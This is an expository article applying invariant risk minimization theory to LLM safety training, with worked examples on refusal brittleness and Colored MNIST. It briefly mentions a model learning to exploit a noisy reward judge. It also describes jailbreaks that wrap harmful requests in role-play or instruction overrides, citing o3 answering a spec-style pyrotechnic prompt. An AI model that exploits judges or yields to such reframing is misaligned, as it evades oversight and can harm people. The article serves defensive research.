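# Invariant Risk Minimization and Domain Generalization Theory Applied to Safety Training

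## What does it mean to treat safety training as learning from several environments?

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that studies how to use data gathered under several conditions to learn a predictor that also works under new ones. For instance, a classifier trained to spot tumors in cell images from a few hospitals may have to work at another hospital. One of the field's main ideas is invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which aims to learn a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal under every condition. Training a language model to decline harmful requests poses a similar problem. Developers train the model on some situations (languages, formats, wordings, tasks) and hope that it will behave safely in others.

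### How safety training works, and how it breaks

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it. Safety training comes afterwards. In refusal training, developers gather requests, label each as safe or unsafe, and train the model to answer the safe ones and decline the others. In preference-based post-training, human raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores answers accordingly, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers that score highly. Developers can also teach refusal this way, because a refusal can earn a high score.

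The resulting behavior is often brittle. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's own o3 model. It supplied the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the prompt was written in the clipped style of an engineering specification, but refused when a prompt asked for the same details in a blunter "tell me how to" form. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, which teaches the model to judge the intent a prompt implies and pays less attention to what an unsafe answer would contain.

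In a jailbreak, an attacker exploits this weakness by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction that overrides earlier ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance" because the harmful intent stays the same while the surface form of the prompt moves the model away from refusing.

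In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of prompts that express one request in several forms. They measured group accuracy, the share of requests that a model handles correctly in every form. On one set of safety prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 84% of the individual prompts right but 18% of the groups, so for most requests it got at least one variant wrong. The size of this gap depends heavily on how many variants a group holds. With ten variants and independent errors, 84% accuracy on individual prompts would also give a group accuracy of about 18%.

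### Environments and worst-case risk

Domain generalization theory keeps track of where data came from. An environment, or domain, is one source or condition under which somebody collects data, with its own probability distribution over pairs of an input $X^e$ and a correct answer $Y^e$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

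The loss $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is. If a wrong answer has loss 1 and a right one has loss 0, the risk is the error rate.

The learner sees data from a finite set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. It has to work on a larger set, all environments, $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the worst case over the larger set:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

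*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) adopts a formal definition of domain generalization as finding the predictor $f$ that minimizes the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, which is the maximum risk across all environments, using data from the training environments alone. For safety, the maximum is a more natural target than an average because an attacker chooses the environment and will choose a bad one.

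The maximum is also very demanding because $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes hypothetical conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues mention environments "where we switch off the Sun". Generalizing to arbitrary environments is impossible, as Robey and colleagues note, so researchers have to assume some structure that relates the unseen environments to the seen ones. Much of what follows depends on which of these assumptions are plausible for prompts.

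The usual way to train, called pooled training or empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges the data from all training environments and minimizes the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment, while the background is an unstable feature (often called spurious) because its relation changes. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's. Merging the two sets of photographs hides this difference, which is the evidence that grass is unstable.

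### From environments to prompts

Wang and colleagues carry this vocabulary over to language models. They start from a latent intent $z$, the thing a request is really about, which the model never observes directly. A prompt context $c$ is one way of expressing an intent, such as a multiple-choice question, an open-ended question or a role-play wrapper. A rendering function $g$ combines the two into the prompt $s = g(z, c)$ that the model receives. The language model, with parameters $\theta$, writes a response $y$, and a reward $r$ scores it. The risk in context $c$ is the expected reward with its sign reversed:

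$$R_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g(z,c))}\,[-r(g(z,c), y, c)]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to the prompt $s$. Contexts now take the place of environments, and the other terms follow.

| In the theory | In safety training |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | One prompt context: a language, a format, a style of request |
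| Training environments | The contexts that developers include in the training data |
| All environments | Every context in which a user or attacker might put a request |
| Pooled training | Minimizing the total risk over the listed contexts, which is standard practice |
| Invariant feature | The intent behind the request |
| Unstable feature | Blunt wording, or anything else that accompanies harm in some contexts only |
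| Worst-case risk | The risk in whichever context suits the attacker best |

An unlisted shift is a change to an environment that the list of training environments does not cover. If the list contains English and French requests in plain prose, a request written in a cipher is an unlisted shift.

"Invariance" has two meanings in this literature. In *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, invariances are transformations of the input that should leave the output unchanged. Robey and colleagues use a similar notion, requiring that $f(x) = f(G(x,e))$, where $G$ converts an input into its form in environment $e$. Training for this kind of invariance requires having the transformation, which a developer can write down or, as Robey and colleagues do, learn from the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for features whose relation to the correct answer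 stays the same across environments, and they present their method as a way to discover invariances that nobody has specified. That would help with shifts a developer has not listed, if the method works.

Neither version determines what should be invariant. Wording is sometimes real evidence of intent. A fireworks professional could well have written the terse specification that o3 answered, and Yuan and colleagues describe that prompt as not inherently malicious. A developer who declares two prompts to be renderings of the same $z$ is making a policy judgment, and the mathematics starts from that judgment.

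### A toy example

The numbers in the following example come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built by tinting images of handwritten digits red or green. In the safety version, a model has two cues for deciding whether to refuse a request.

One cue is the model's reading of the request's intent, which matches the right answer 75% of the time in every environment. It is sometimes wrong because people hide their purposes and some requests are ambiguous.

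The other cue is wording. Blunt wording points toward refusal and mild wording toward an answer. This cue matches the correct decision 80% of the time in training environment A and 90% in training environment B. In deployment, the match drops to 10% because attackers phrase things politely and ordinary users ask bluntly about harmless matters, such as how to kill a computer process. Assume that harmful and harmless requests are equally common and that the two cues' errors are independent.

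| Accuracy of the rule | A | B | Training average | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the wording | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the intent | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If we pool equal amounts of data from A and B, the wording is right 85% of the time. When the cues agree, following either one gives the same answer. When they conflict, the wording is right and the intent wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25 = 21.25\%$ of all requests, and the intent is right and the wording wrong in $0.15 \times 0.75 = 11.25\%$. The wording is therefore right in about 65% of conflicts, so the best rule on the pooled data is to follow the wording every time, which is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in deployment.

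Nothing went wrong in the optimization, and more data from A and B would not help. A held-out test drawn from A and B would make things worse by confirming that following the wording is better by ten points. Following the wording is also the better choice within each environment, since the wording is right in 57% of the cases where the two cues conflict in A and 75% in B. But these odds differ between the environments, and invariant risk minimization uses that difference to tell the two cues apart.

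The ranking reverses under worst-case risk. Following the wording is wrong 90% of the time in deployment, while following the intent is wrong at most 25% of the time in any environment. If the set of all environments includes one where the wording agrees with the right answer exactly half the time, and so carries no information, no rule can have a worst-case error below 25%.

Real networks give results close to the calculated ones. On Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape stands in for intent and the color for wording, Arjovsky and colleagues found that pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the reversed test environment. The first figure exceeds the 85% ceiling, presumably because the network fitted some noise in its training images. A perfectly invariant model would get 75% in both.

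Robey and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between environments, from concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Colored MNIST is a case of concept shift. So is the toy example, because the right decision for the same pair of cues differs between training and deployment. Wang and colleagues' rendering function suggests covariate shift instead, since the intent fixes the right answer and a reader who understood every prompt perfectly would decide the same way everywhere. The toy example simplifies this by giving the model only two crude cues, so the model cannot decide the same way everywhere and still be right.

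It is unclear which description fits a large language model better. If a capable model can recover the intent from almost any prompt, the case for special methods is weaker. Arjovsky and colleagues concede this in the dialogue that closes their paper. They say that when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, pooled training can also reach invariance, although it would need data from many environments.

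### Known labels and learned rewards

In the toy example, each request has a right answer that the learner sees during training, and the theory assumes the same. But a language model writes text, many different responses to one prompt may be acceptable, and the learner usually sees a score from another model instead of a right answer. For example, the GPT-5 training that Yuan and colleagues describe multiplies the scores of two reward models, one that rates a response's safety from 0 to 1 and one that rates its helpfulness. That system also learns to give partial, high-level help, which the categories "refuse" and "answer" don't capture.

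These scores vary in quality. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule can check a multiple-choice answer, whereas an open-ended response needs a judge that is noisy and that the model can learn to exploit. They write the open-ended reward as $r_{true} + \alpha h$, where $h$ is a surface quality that the judge rewards and $\alpha$ is its strength. A low measured risk in some environment may then reflect only a high $h$.

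A bias shared across environments is a bigger problem for the theory than ordinary noise. If one judge scores every environment and always favors, say, an apologetic tone, that tone has the same relation to the reward in all of them. It is then an invariant feature by the definition above, so a method that keeps stable features will keep it.

### Two strategies

Developers who want a model to behave safely under shifts they haven't listed can, broadly, either list more environments or act on the harmful computation inside the model.

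In the toy example, adding a third training environment can make pooled training follow intent instead of wording. Suppose environment C is the same size as A and B, but wording agrees with the right answer only 30% of the time. Wording's average agreement then falls to 67%, below the 75% for intent. Any figure below 55% in C would have the same effect. But C only breaks the link between wording and refusal. If every request in A, B and C is in English, the data contain no evidence about whether the learned behavior depends on English.

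Much practical work takes this approach. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions of them and trains the model to refuse both. Augmented refusal training, a baseline defense in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), adds examples in which the response starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal.

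Representation-targeting training acts on the activations that accompany harmful output, where activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The hope is that harmful responses pass through similar internal states whatever the prompt, so that training on those states also covers contexts nobody listed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* includes two other defenses of this kind in its comparison. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations until the model produces harmful behavior, then trains it to resist the perturbation. DeepRefusal deletes the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusal, at random layers and positions, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

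Whether harmful responses share internal states across contexts is an empirical question. Developers also still need a list of harmful examples to find those states.

Where a method acts in the model also does not always determine which shifts it covers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to behave identically with and without irrelevant cues in the prompt, and one of their two versions enforces this on the activations. That version still learns from pairs of prompts that somebody chose, so for unlisted shifts it belongs with the methods that add to the list of shifts.

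## How does invariant risk minimization separate stable features from unstable ones?

In the toy refusal example, wording is a more reliable cue in environment B than in A, while the model's reading of intent is equally reliable in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this difference between the cues into a training objective. It builds on invariant causal prediction, an older statistical method that uses hypothesis tests to look for the same kind of difference.

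### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that the distribution of a variable $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same when somebody interferes with other variables in the system but leaves $Y$ itself alone. The distribution of $Y$ given one of its effects, or given only some of its causes, can change. So if a set of variables keeps the same relation to $Y$ under many different conditions, it is a candidate for the set of causes.

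The main version of the method is linear. It assumes that there is some set of variables $S^*$, with coefficients $\gamma^*$, such that in every environment

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The method goes through every subset of the observed variables. For each one it tests whether a regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients in all environments, and whether the residuals (the errors left over) have the same spread. It keeps the subsets that pass and reports only the variables that all of them share.

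The test wrongly rejects the true set $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, say 5%. Whenever $S^*$ passes, the intersection of all the passing sets can't contain anything outside $S^*$. So with probability at least 95%, the intersection contains no false causes.

In one application, Peters and colleagues use data from gene knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout data than in the undisturbed data, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. After conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

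In exchange for its guarantee, the method often identifies few causes or none. With a single environment, the empty set passes automatically, so the intersection is empty and the method identifies no causes. Merging two environments into one also reduces the number of causes it can identify, for the same reason that pooled training hides the evidence against wording. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the answer easily collapses to the empty set when the environments don't differ enough.

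The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 variables already have about a million subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relationships and exact knowledge of the correlations. This means no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Images and text pose a more basic obstacle, because the method selects among variables that somebody has already measured and assumes that some of them are causes. That makes sense for genes but is awkward for pixels, because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, no particular pixel makes an animal a cow. Prompts have the same problem. The observed variables are words in positions, and no subset of positions is the intent, which depends on how the words combine ("kill" means one thing before "a process"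 and another before "my neighbor"). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) explains that IRM searches over transformations of the whole input, whereas earlier methods chose subsets of given features.

### Three variables and three regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a small example in which $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

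$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is a fresh Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, using two training environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression on $X_1$, $X_2$, or both gives the following coefficients.

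| Regression | Formula | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| On $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| On both: coefficient of $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| On both: coefficient of $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

$X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise, so the regression on both variables relies heavily on $X_2$, and more heavily the noisier $Y$ is. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone keeps the same coefficient across environments. That coefficient is 1 because $Y$'s equation multiplies $X_1$ by 1 in both environments.

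The best predictor on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$. But Arjovsky and colleagues allow other environments to change $X_2$ arbitrarily, for example by fixing it at a million. The pooled predictor would then be off by more than 900,000, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$, the only predictor with a finite worst-case risk, would do as well as before.

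Invariant causal prediction fails on this example. The residuals of the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects the true cause along with every other candidate. IRM requires only that the best prediction rule stay the same across environments, even if the residual variance changes.

Unlike IRM, some methods for adapting a model to a new environment look for a representation whose distribution is the same everywhere. This would discard $X_1$ because its variance changes, even though its relation to $Y$ does not. In safety training, a model built on such a representation would have to refuse equally often in an environment where half the requests are harmful and in one where only a tenth are.

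### The definition and the two-level problem

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues say "classifier" even when the prediction is a number.) The representation elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if one and the same classifier is optimal on top of it in all of them:

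$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

For squared error, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the optimal classifier outputs the average of $Y$ given the features. The definition then amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In the three-variable example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies this. So does one that maps every input to zero, since the average of $Y$ is zero in each environment, but it is useless for prediction. Invariance therefore isn't enough, and IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss:

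$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

This two-level problem is impractical to solve for a neural network. Checking a single candidate for $\Phi$ requires training to find the best classifier in each environment, and the outer search has to check many candidates.

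### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty. The learner minimizes

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that costs relative to ordinary loss.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the environment, which has a closed formula when $w$ is a linear regression. It is a bad penalty, and the three-variable example makes it possible to see why. Take the representation $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The invariant solution is $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier multiplies the second feature by $\sigma^2 / (c(\sigma^2+1))$,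 so when $c$ gets smaller this coefficient grows to compensate. The squared distance works out to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

which goes to infinity as $c$ approaches zero and then drops to zero when $c$ is exactly zero. Gradient descent can't find a minimum like that. Worse, the penalty falls as $c$ grows, so following its slope means letting in more and more of the unstable variable. (Arjovsky and colleagues describe the penalty as approaching zero for large $c$. With the coefficients of their own example it levels off at about 0.83 for $\sigma^2 = 10$, but the slope points the same way.)

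Their replacement avoids computing the best classifier. In linear regression the optimal $w$ solves a set of equations known as the normal equations, and the new penalty is the squared gap between their two sides:

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e] \right\|^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a parabola with its lowest point at $c = 0$.

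Training could still make the penalty vanish without changing the model's behavior. If a learner multiplies $\Phi$ by 0.01 and $w$ by 100, every prediction stays the same but the penalty shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of $w$, one can prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors, fixing $w$ at the scalar 1.0 is enough. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ remains only as a dummy multiplier.

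With squared error, the gap in the normal equations is now the derivative of the loss with respect to this multiplier, up to a constant factor. Other differentiable losses have such a derivative too, so the penalty carries over to them, and the result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The penalty measures whether the model's confidence suits each environment. If scaling up all of the model's scores by 1% lowers the loss in an environment, the model was underconfident there, and if scaling them down lowers the loss, it was overconfident. The penalty is zero only when neither change helps in any training environment. For a convex loss, larger rescalings then don't help either, as Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*.

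A predictor that relies on an unstable feature has trouble meeting this condition, because the feature is more reliable in some environments than in others. But the condition only checks whether rescaling the scores would improve the predictions, while the definition of an invariant predictor requires that no change to the classifier would improve them in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues recognized this gap and left open whether some non-invariant predictors could satisfy the penalty and still have a low loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) later showed simple cases where this happens.

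The penalty isn't convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. The square of a noisy gradient estimate is also larger, on average, than the square of the true gradient, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate random batches.

### The refusal example again

In the toy refusal example, a cue meets the definition if it means the same thing in A and in B. The table lists the probability that refusing is correct, given the information about the request that the representation contains.

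| What the representation reveals | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt wording | 80% | 90% |
| Harmful-looking intent | 75% | 75% |
| Harmful-looking intent and blunt wording | 92% | 96% |
| Harmful-looking intent and mild wording | 43% | 25% |

A representation that keeps only the wording fails because the best classifier on top of it is 80% confident about a blunt request in A and 90% confident in B. A representation that keeps both wording and intent fails for the same reason, while one that keeps only intent passes.

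Wording fails the test only because squared error and cross-entropy depend on how confident each prediction is, as well as whether it is right. If the loss counted only wrong decisions, "refuse when the wording is blunt" would be the best use of the wording in both environments, and wording would pass.

The penalty in IRMv1 reaches the same verdict here, and the arithmetic is short. Kamath and colleagues analyze Colored MNIST with a model of two binary cues that has exactly these numbers. Write $Y = 1$ when refusing is right and $Y = -1$ when answering is, code the two cues in the same way, and let the predictor be a weighted sum, $f = p \cdot \text{intent} + q \cdot \text{wording}$. With squared error, the penalty in an environment is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ there, which gives one equation for A and one for B:

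$$p^2 + q^2 + 0.6\,pq = 0.5\,p + 0.6\,q$$
$$p^2 + q^2 + 0.8\,pq = 0.5\,p + 0.8\,q$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $0.2\,pq = 0.2\,q$, so either $q = 0$ or $p = 1$. Putting $p = 1$ back into the equation for A gives $q^2 = -0.5$, which is impossible. So $q = 0$, and the wording gets no weight. Both equations then reduce to $p^2 = 0.5\,p$, so $p$ is either 0 or 0.5. Kamath and colleagues likewise find only two invariant predictors for this kind of problem, one that always outputs zero and one that depends on the stable cue alone. IRM selects $p = 0.5$ because its loss (half the squared error) is 0.375 in each environment, compared with 0.5 for the zero predictor. Other error rates can leave a second solution in which the wording keeps some weight, which causes the failure that Kamath and colleagues found.

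IRMv1 penalizes violations of these equations but doesn't rule them out. Wording is so useful in training that the learned predictor will still use it if $\lambda$ is too small. The best predictor on the pooled data that uses wording alone is $f = 0.7 \cdot \text{wording}$. It is slightly overconfident in A and slightly underconfident in B, and its penalties add up to about 0.01. Its total loss over the two environments is 0.51, against 0.75 for the predictor that uses intent, so the intent predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 25. For the intent predictor to beat the best pooled predictor overall, which combines both cues, $\lambda$ has to be at least 87.

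Kamath and colleagues calculate that the pooled predictor has a loss of 0.985 in the deployment environment, about twice the loss of always outputting zero. The intent predictor's loss stays at 0.375.

This protection lowers accuracy on the training mix by ten points. Gu and colleagues discuss the same loss for cows and camels. If the usual background accompanies the animal in 95% of one country's photographs and 70% of another's, an invariant predictor ignores the background. That is the best choice for a country where the usual background never appears with its animal, but it wastes information wherever the association holds in more than half the photographs. A developer whose users mostly resemble A and B would give up accuracy on ordinary requests to guard against attackers.

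### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on simulated data and then on Colored MNIST, the set of tinted digits that the toy example's numbers come from. The simulations extend the three-variable example to ten causes and ten effects. Some versions add a hidden variable that influences everything, or scramble the inputs so that no observed variable is purely a cause or an effect. In all eight versions, IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than pooled training and invariant causal prediction did. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the true causes.

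The Colored MNIST experiment made the method known. Its designers labeled each image 0 if the digit was between 0 and 4 and 1 if it was between 5 and 9, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so predictions based on shape alone can be at most 75% accurate. They then set each image's color according to its final label, flipping the color with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The color is an effect of the label, as $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. They trained small neural networks and averaged the results over ten runs.

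| Accuracy | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 raised the test accuracy by about 50 points without information about which feature was unstable. It came within about six points of networks trained on images whose color had been removed by hand. IRMv1 still relied on color to some extent, and its accuracy was four points lower in test than in training. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each score the network gave, the curves for the different environments differed at the extreme scores. They suspect that there were too few images with such scores to estimate the difference.

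The result held when Yoshida and Slavakis repeated the test with ResNet-18, a larger, standard image-recognition network. Test accuracy was 30.9% with pooled training and 64.7% with IRMv1. However, they also argue that the penalty protects poorly when the training environments are very similar.

Colored MNIST is a favorable case for IRM because its designers knew which feature was unstable and built two environments that differ only in that feature's reliability. Developers of safety training have no such guarantee about the languages and formats they use as environments. IRM's gain also depends on the environments flipping different percentages of the colors, 20% and 10%. If both had flipped 15%, color would have met the definition of an invariant feature on the training data, and IRM would have used it just as pooled training does.

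## When does invariance on the training list extend to environments outside it?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) enforces invariance only across the training environments. Safety training also needs invariance to hold in other environments, which IRM does not guarantee in general. Several theorems give conditions under which it does hold, based on how much the training environments differ, how many there are, and what one assumes about the other environments.

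### Environments that are too similar

Suppose that in the toy refusal example, the wording now matches the right decision 90% of the time in both training environments, A and B, but still only 10% of the time in deployment.

A and B then have the same distribution, so IRM's constraint excludes nothing, and IRM returns the same predictor as pooled training. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) makes the same point about a list with a single environment, where an invariant predictor is simply one that minimizes the training loss.

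The penalty in IRMv1 doesn't help either. With 80% and 90%, the zero-penalty conditions for A and B were two different equations, which together forced the weight on wording, $q$, to be zero. Now both environments give the same equation for $q$ and the weight on intent, $p$:

$$p^2 + q^2 + 0.8\,pq = 0.5\,p + 0.8\,q$$

One equation in two unknowns has a curve of solutions, and the pooled predictor, with $p \approx 0.21$ and $q \approx 0.71$, lies on it. Its penalty is zero, so raising $\lambda$ has no effect. Its training loss is 0.16, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses intent alone, but its deployment loss is 1.18.

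A better penalty would not help, because the data from A and B would be identical in a second world where the cues swap roles. In that world, wording stays 90% reliable everywhere and the model's reading of intent fails in deployment. Any method that learns only from these data returns the same predictor in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. Choosing between the worlds takes outside knowledge, such as a developer's judgment that wording shouldn't matter. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the unstable features. If the average values of those features are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant directions.

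Near-duplicate environments are probably more common than exact duplicates. If wording predicts the label correctly 89% of the time in A and 91% in B, the two equations differ again and the exact solution uses only intent. But the $\lambda$ at which the intent predictor beats the best wording-only predictor rises from about 25 to about 760. Distinguishing 89% from 91% at two standard errors also takes about 1,800 requests per environment, compared with about 100 for distinguishing 80% from 90%.

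How a developer divides the data therefore matters a lot. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one large dataset don't count as diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce real differences, but it can also destroy the invariance of interest. Suppose a developer puts requests that a moderator flagged into one environment and the rest into another. Flagging depends on whether the request was harmful, so harmful-looking intent will predict actual harm differently in the two environments, and IRM may discard it.

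### Counting environments when features are linear

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance does extend to unlisted environments if the list is long and varied enough. Their setting is

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

Here $Z_1^e$ contains the stable features, $\gamma$ is a fixed set of coefficients, and $\varepsilon^e$ is zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1^e$. The unstable features $Z_2^e$ can be correlated with the noise in any way, and the correlation can differ between environments. The learner is given only $X^e$, a $d$-dimensional mixture of the two groups of features from which a linear map can recover $Z_1^e$.

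Let the representation $\Phi$ be a matrix of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent features. If there are about

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they lie in "linear general position", then a nonzero linear predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. (The definition of general position asks for more than this number, while the theorem asks for at least this number.) Linear general position of degree $r$ means that for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

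$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e],$$

one for each environment, span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Loosely, the environments have to differ from each other in enough independent ways.

The reason this works takes only a few lines. Write the learned predictor as $v \cdot X$ and the ideal one, which uses only the stable features, as $v^* \cdot X$. If the learned predictor is invariant across the training environments, the normal equations of linear regression hold in each of them, and they rearrange to

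$$\Phi\left(\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]\right) = 0$$

So $\Phi$ maps all these vectors to zero, which means they span at most $d - r$ dimensions. If $v$ differed from $v^*$, general position would make them span more than that, so $v = v^*$. The extra $d/r$ environments are there because the condition has to hold for every possible $x$ at once. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that the condition fails only on a set of measure zero, so environments with generic differences will satisfy it.

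With $d = 100$ and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives $100 - 10 + 10 = 100$ environments. It gives 199 for rank 1 and 52 for rank 50, so higher-rank representations need fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, since two or three environments were enough in their experiments. The theorem doesn't explain the best known of these successes, Colored MNIST, which Kamath and colleagues point out is outside its setting because flipping a label at random is not the same as adding independent noise.

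Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, criticize the theorem on another ground: nothing in the IRM objective determines the rank of the learned representation, so the theorem motivates the objective without guaranteeing anything about its solution. They study classification instead, and get an exact threshold. In their model a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the hidden features depend on it through

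$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while those of the unstable features $z_e$ change with the environment. There are $d_e$ unstable dimensions, and the learner gets unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If $f$ is linear, then apart from degenerate coincidences, IRM's solution is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$.

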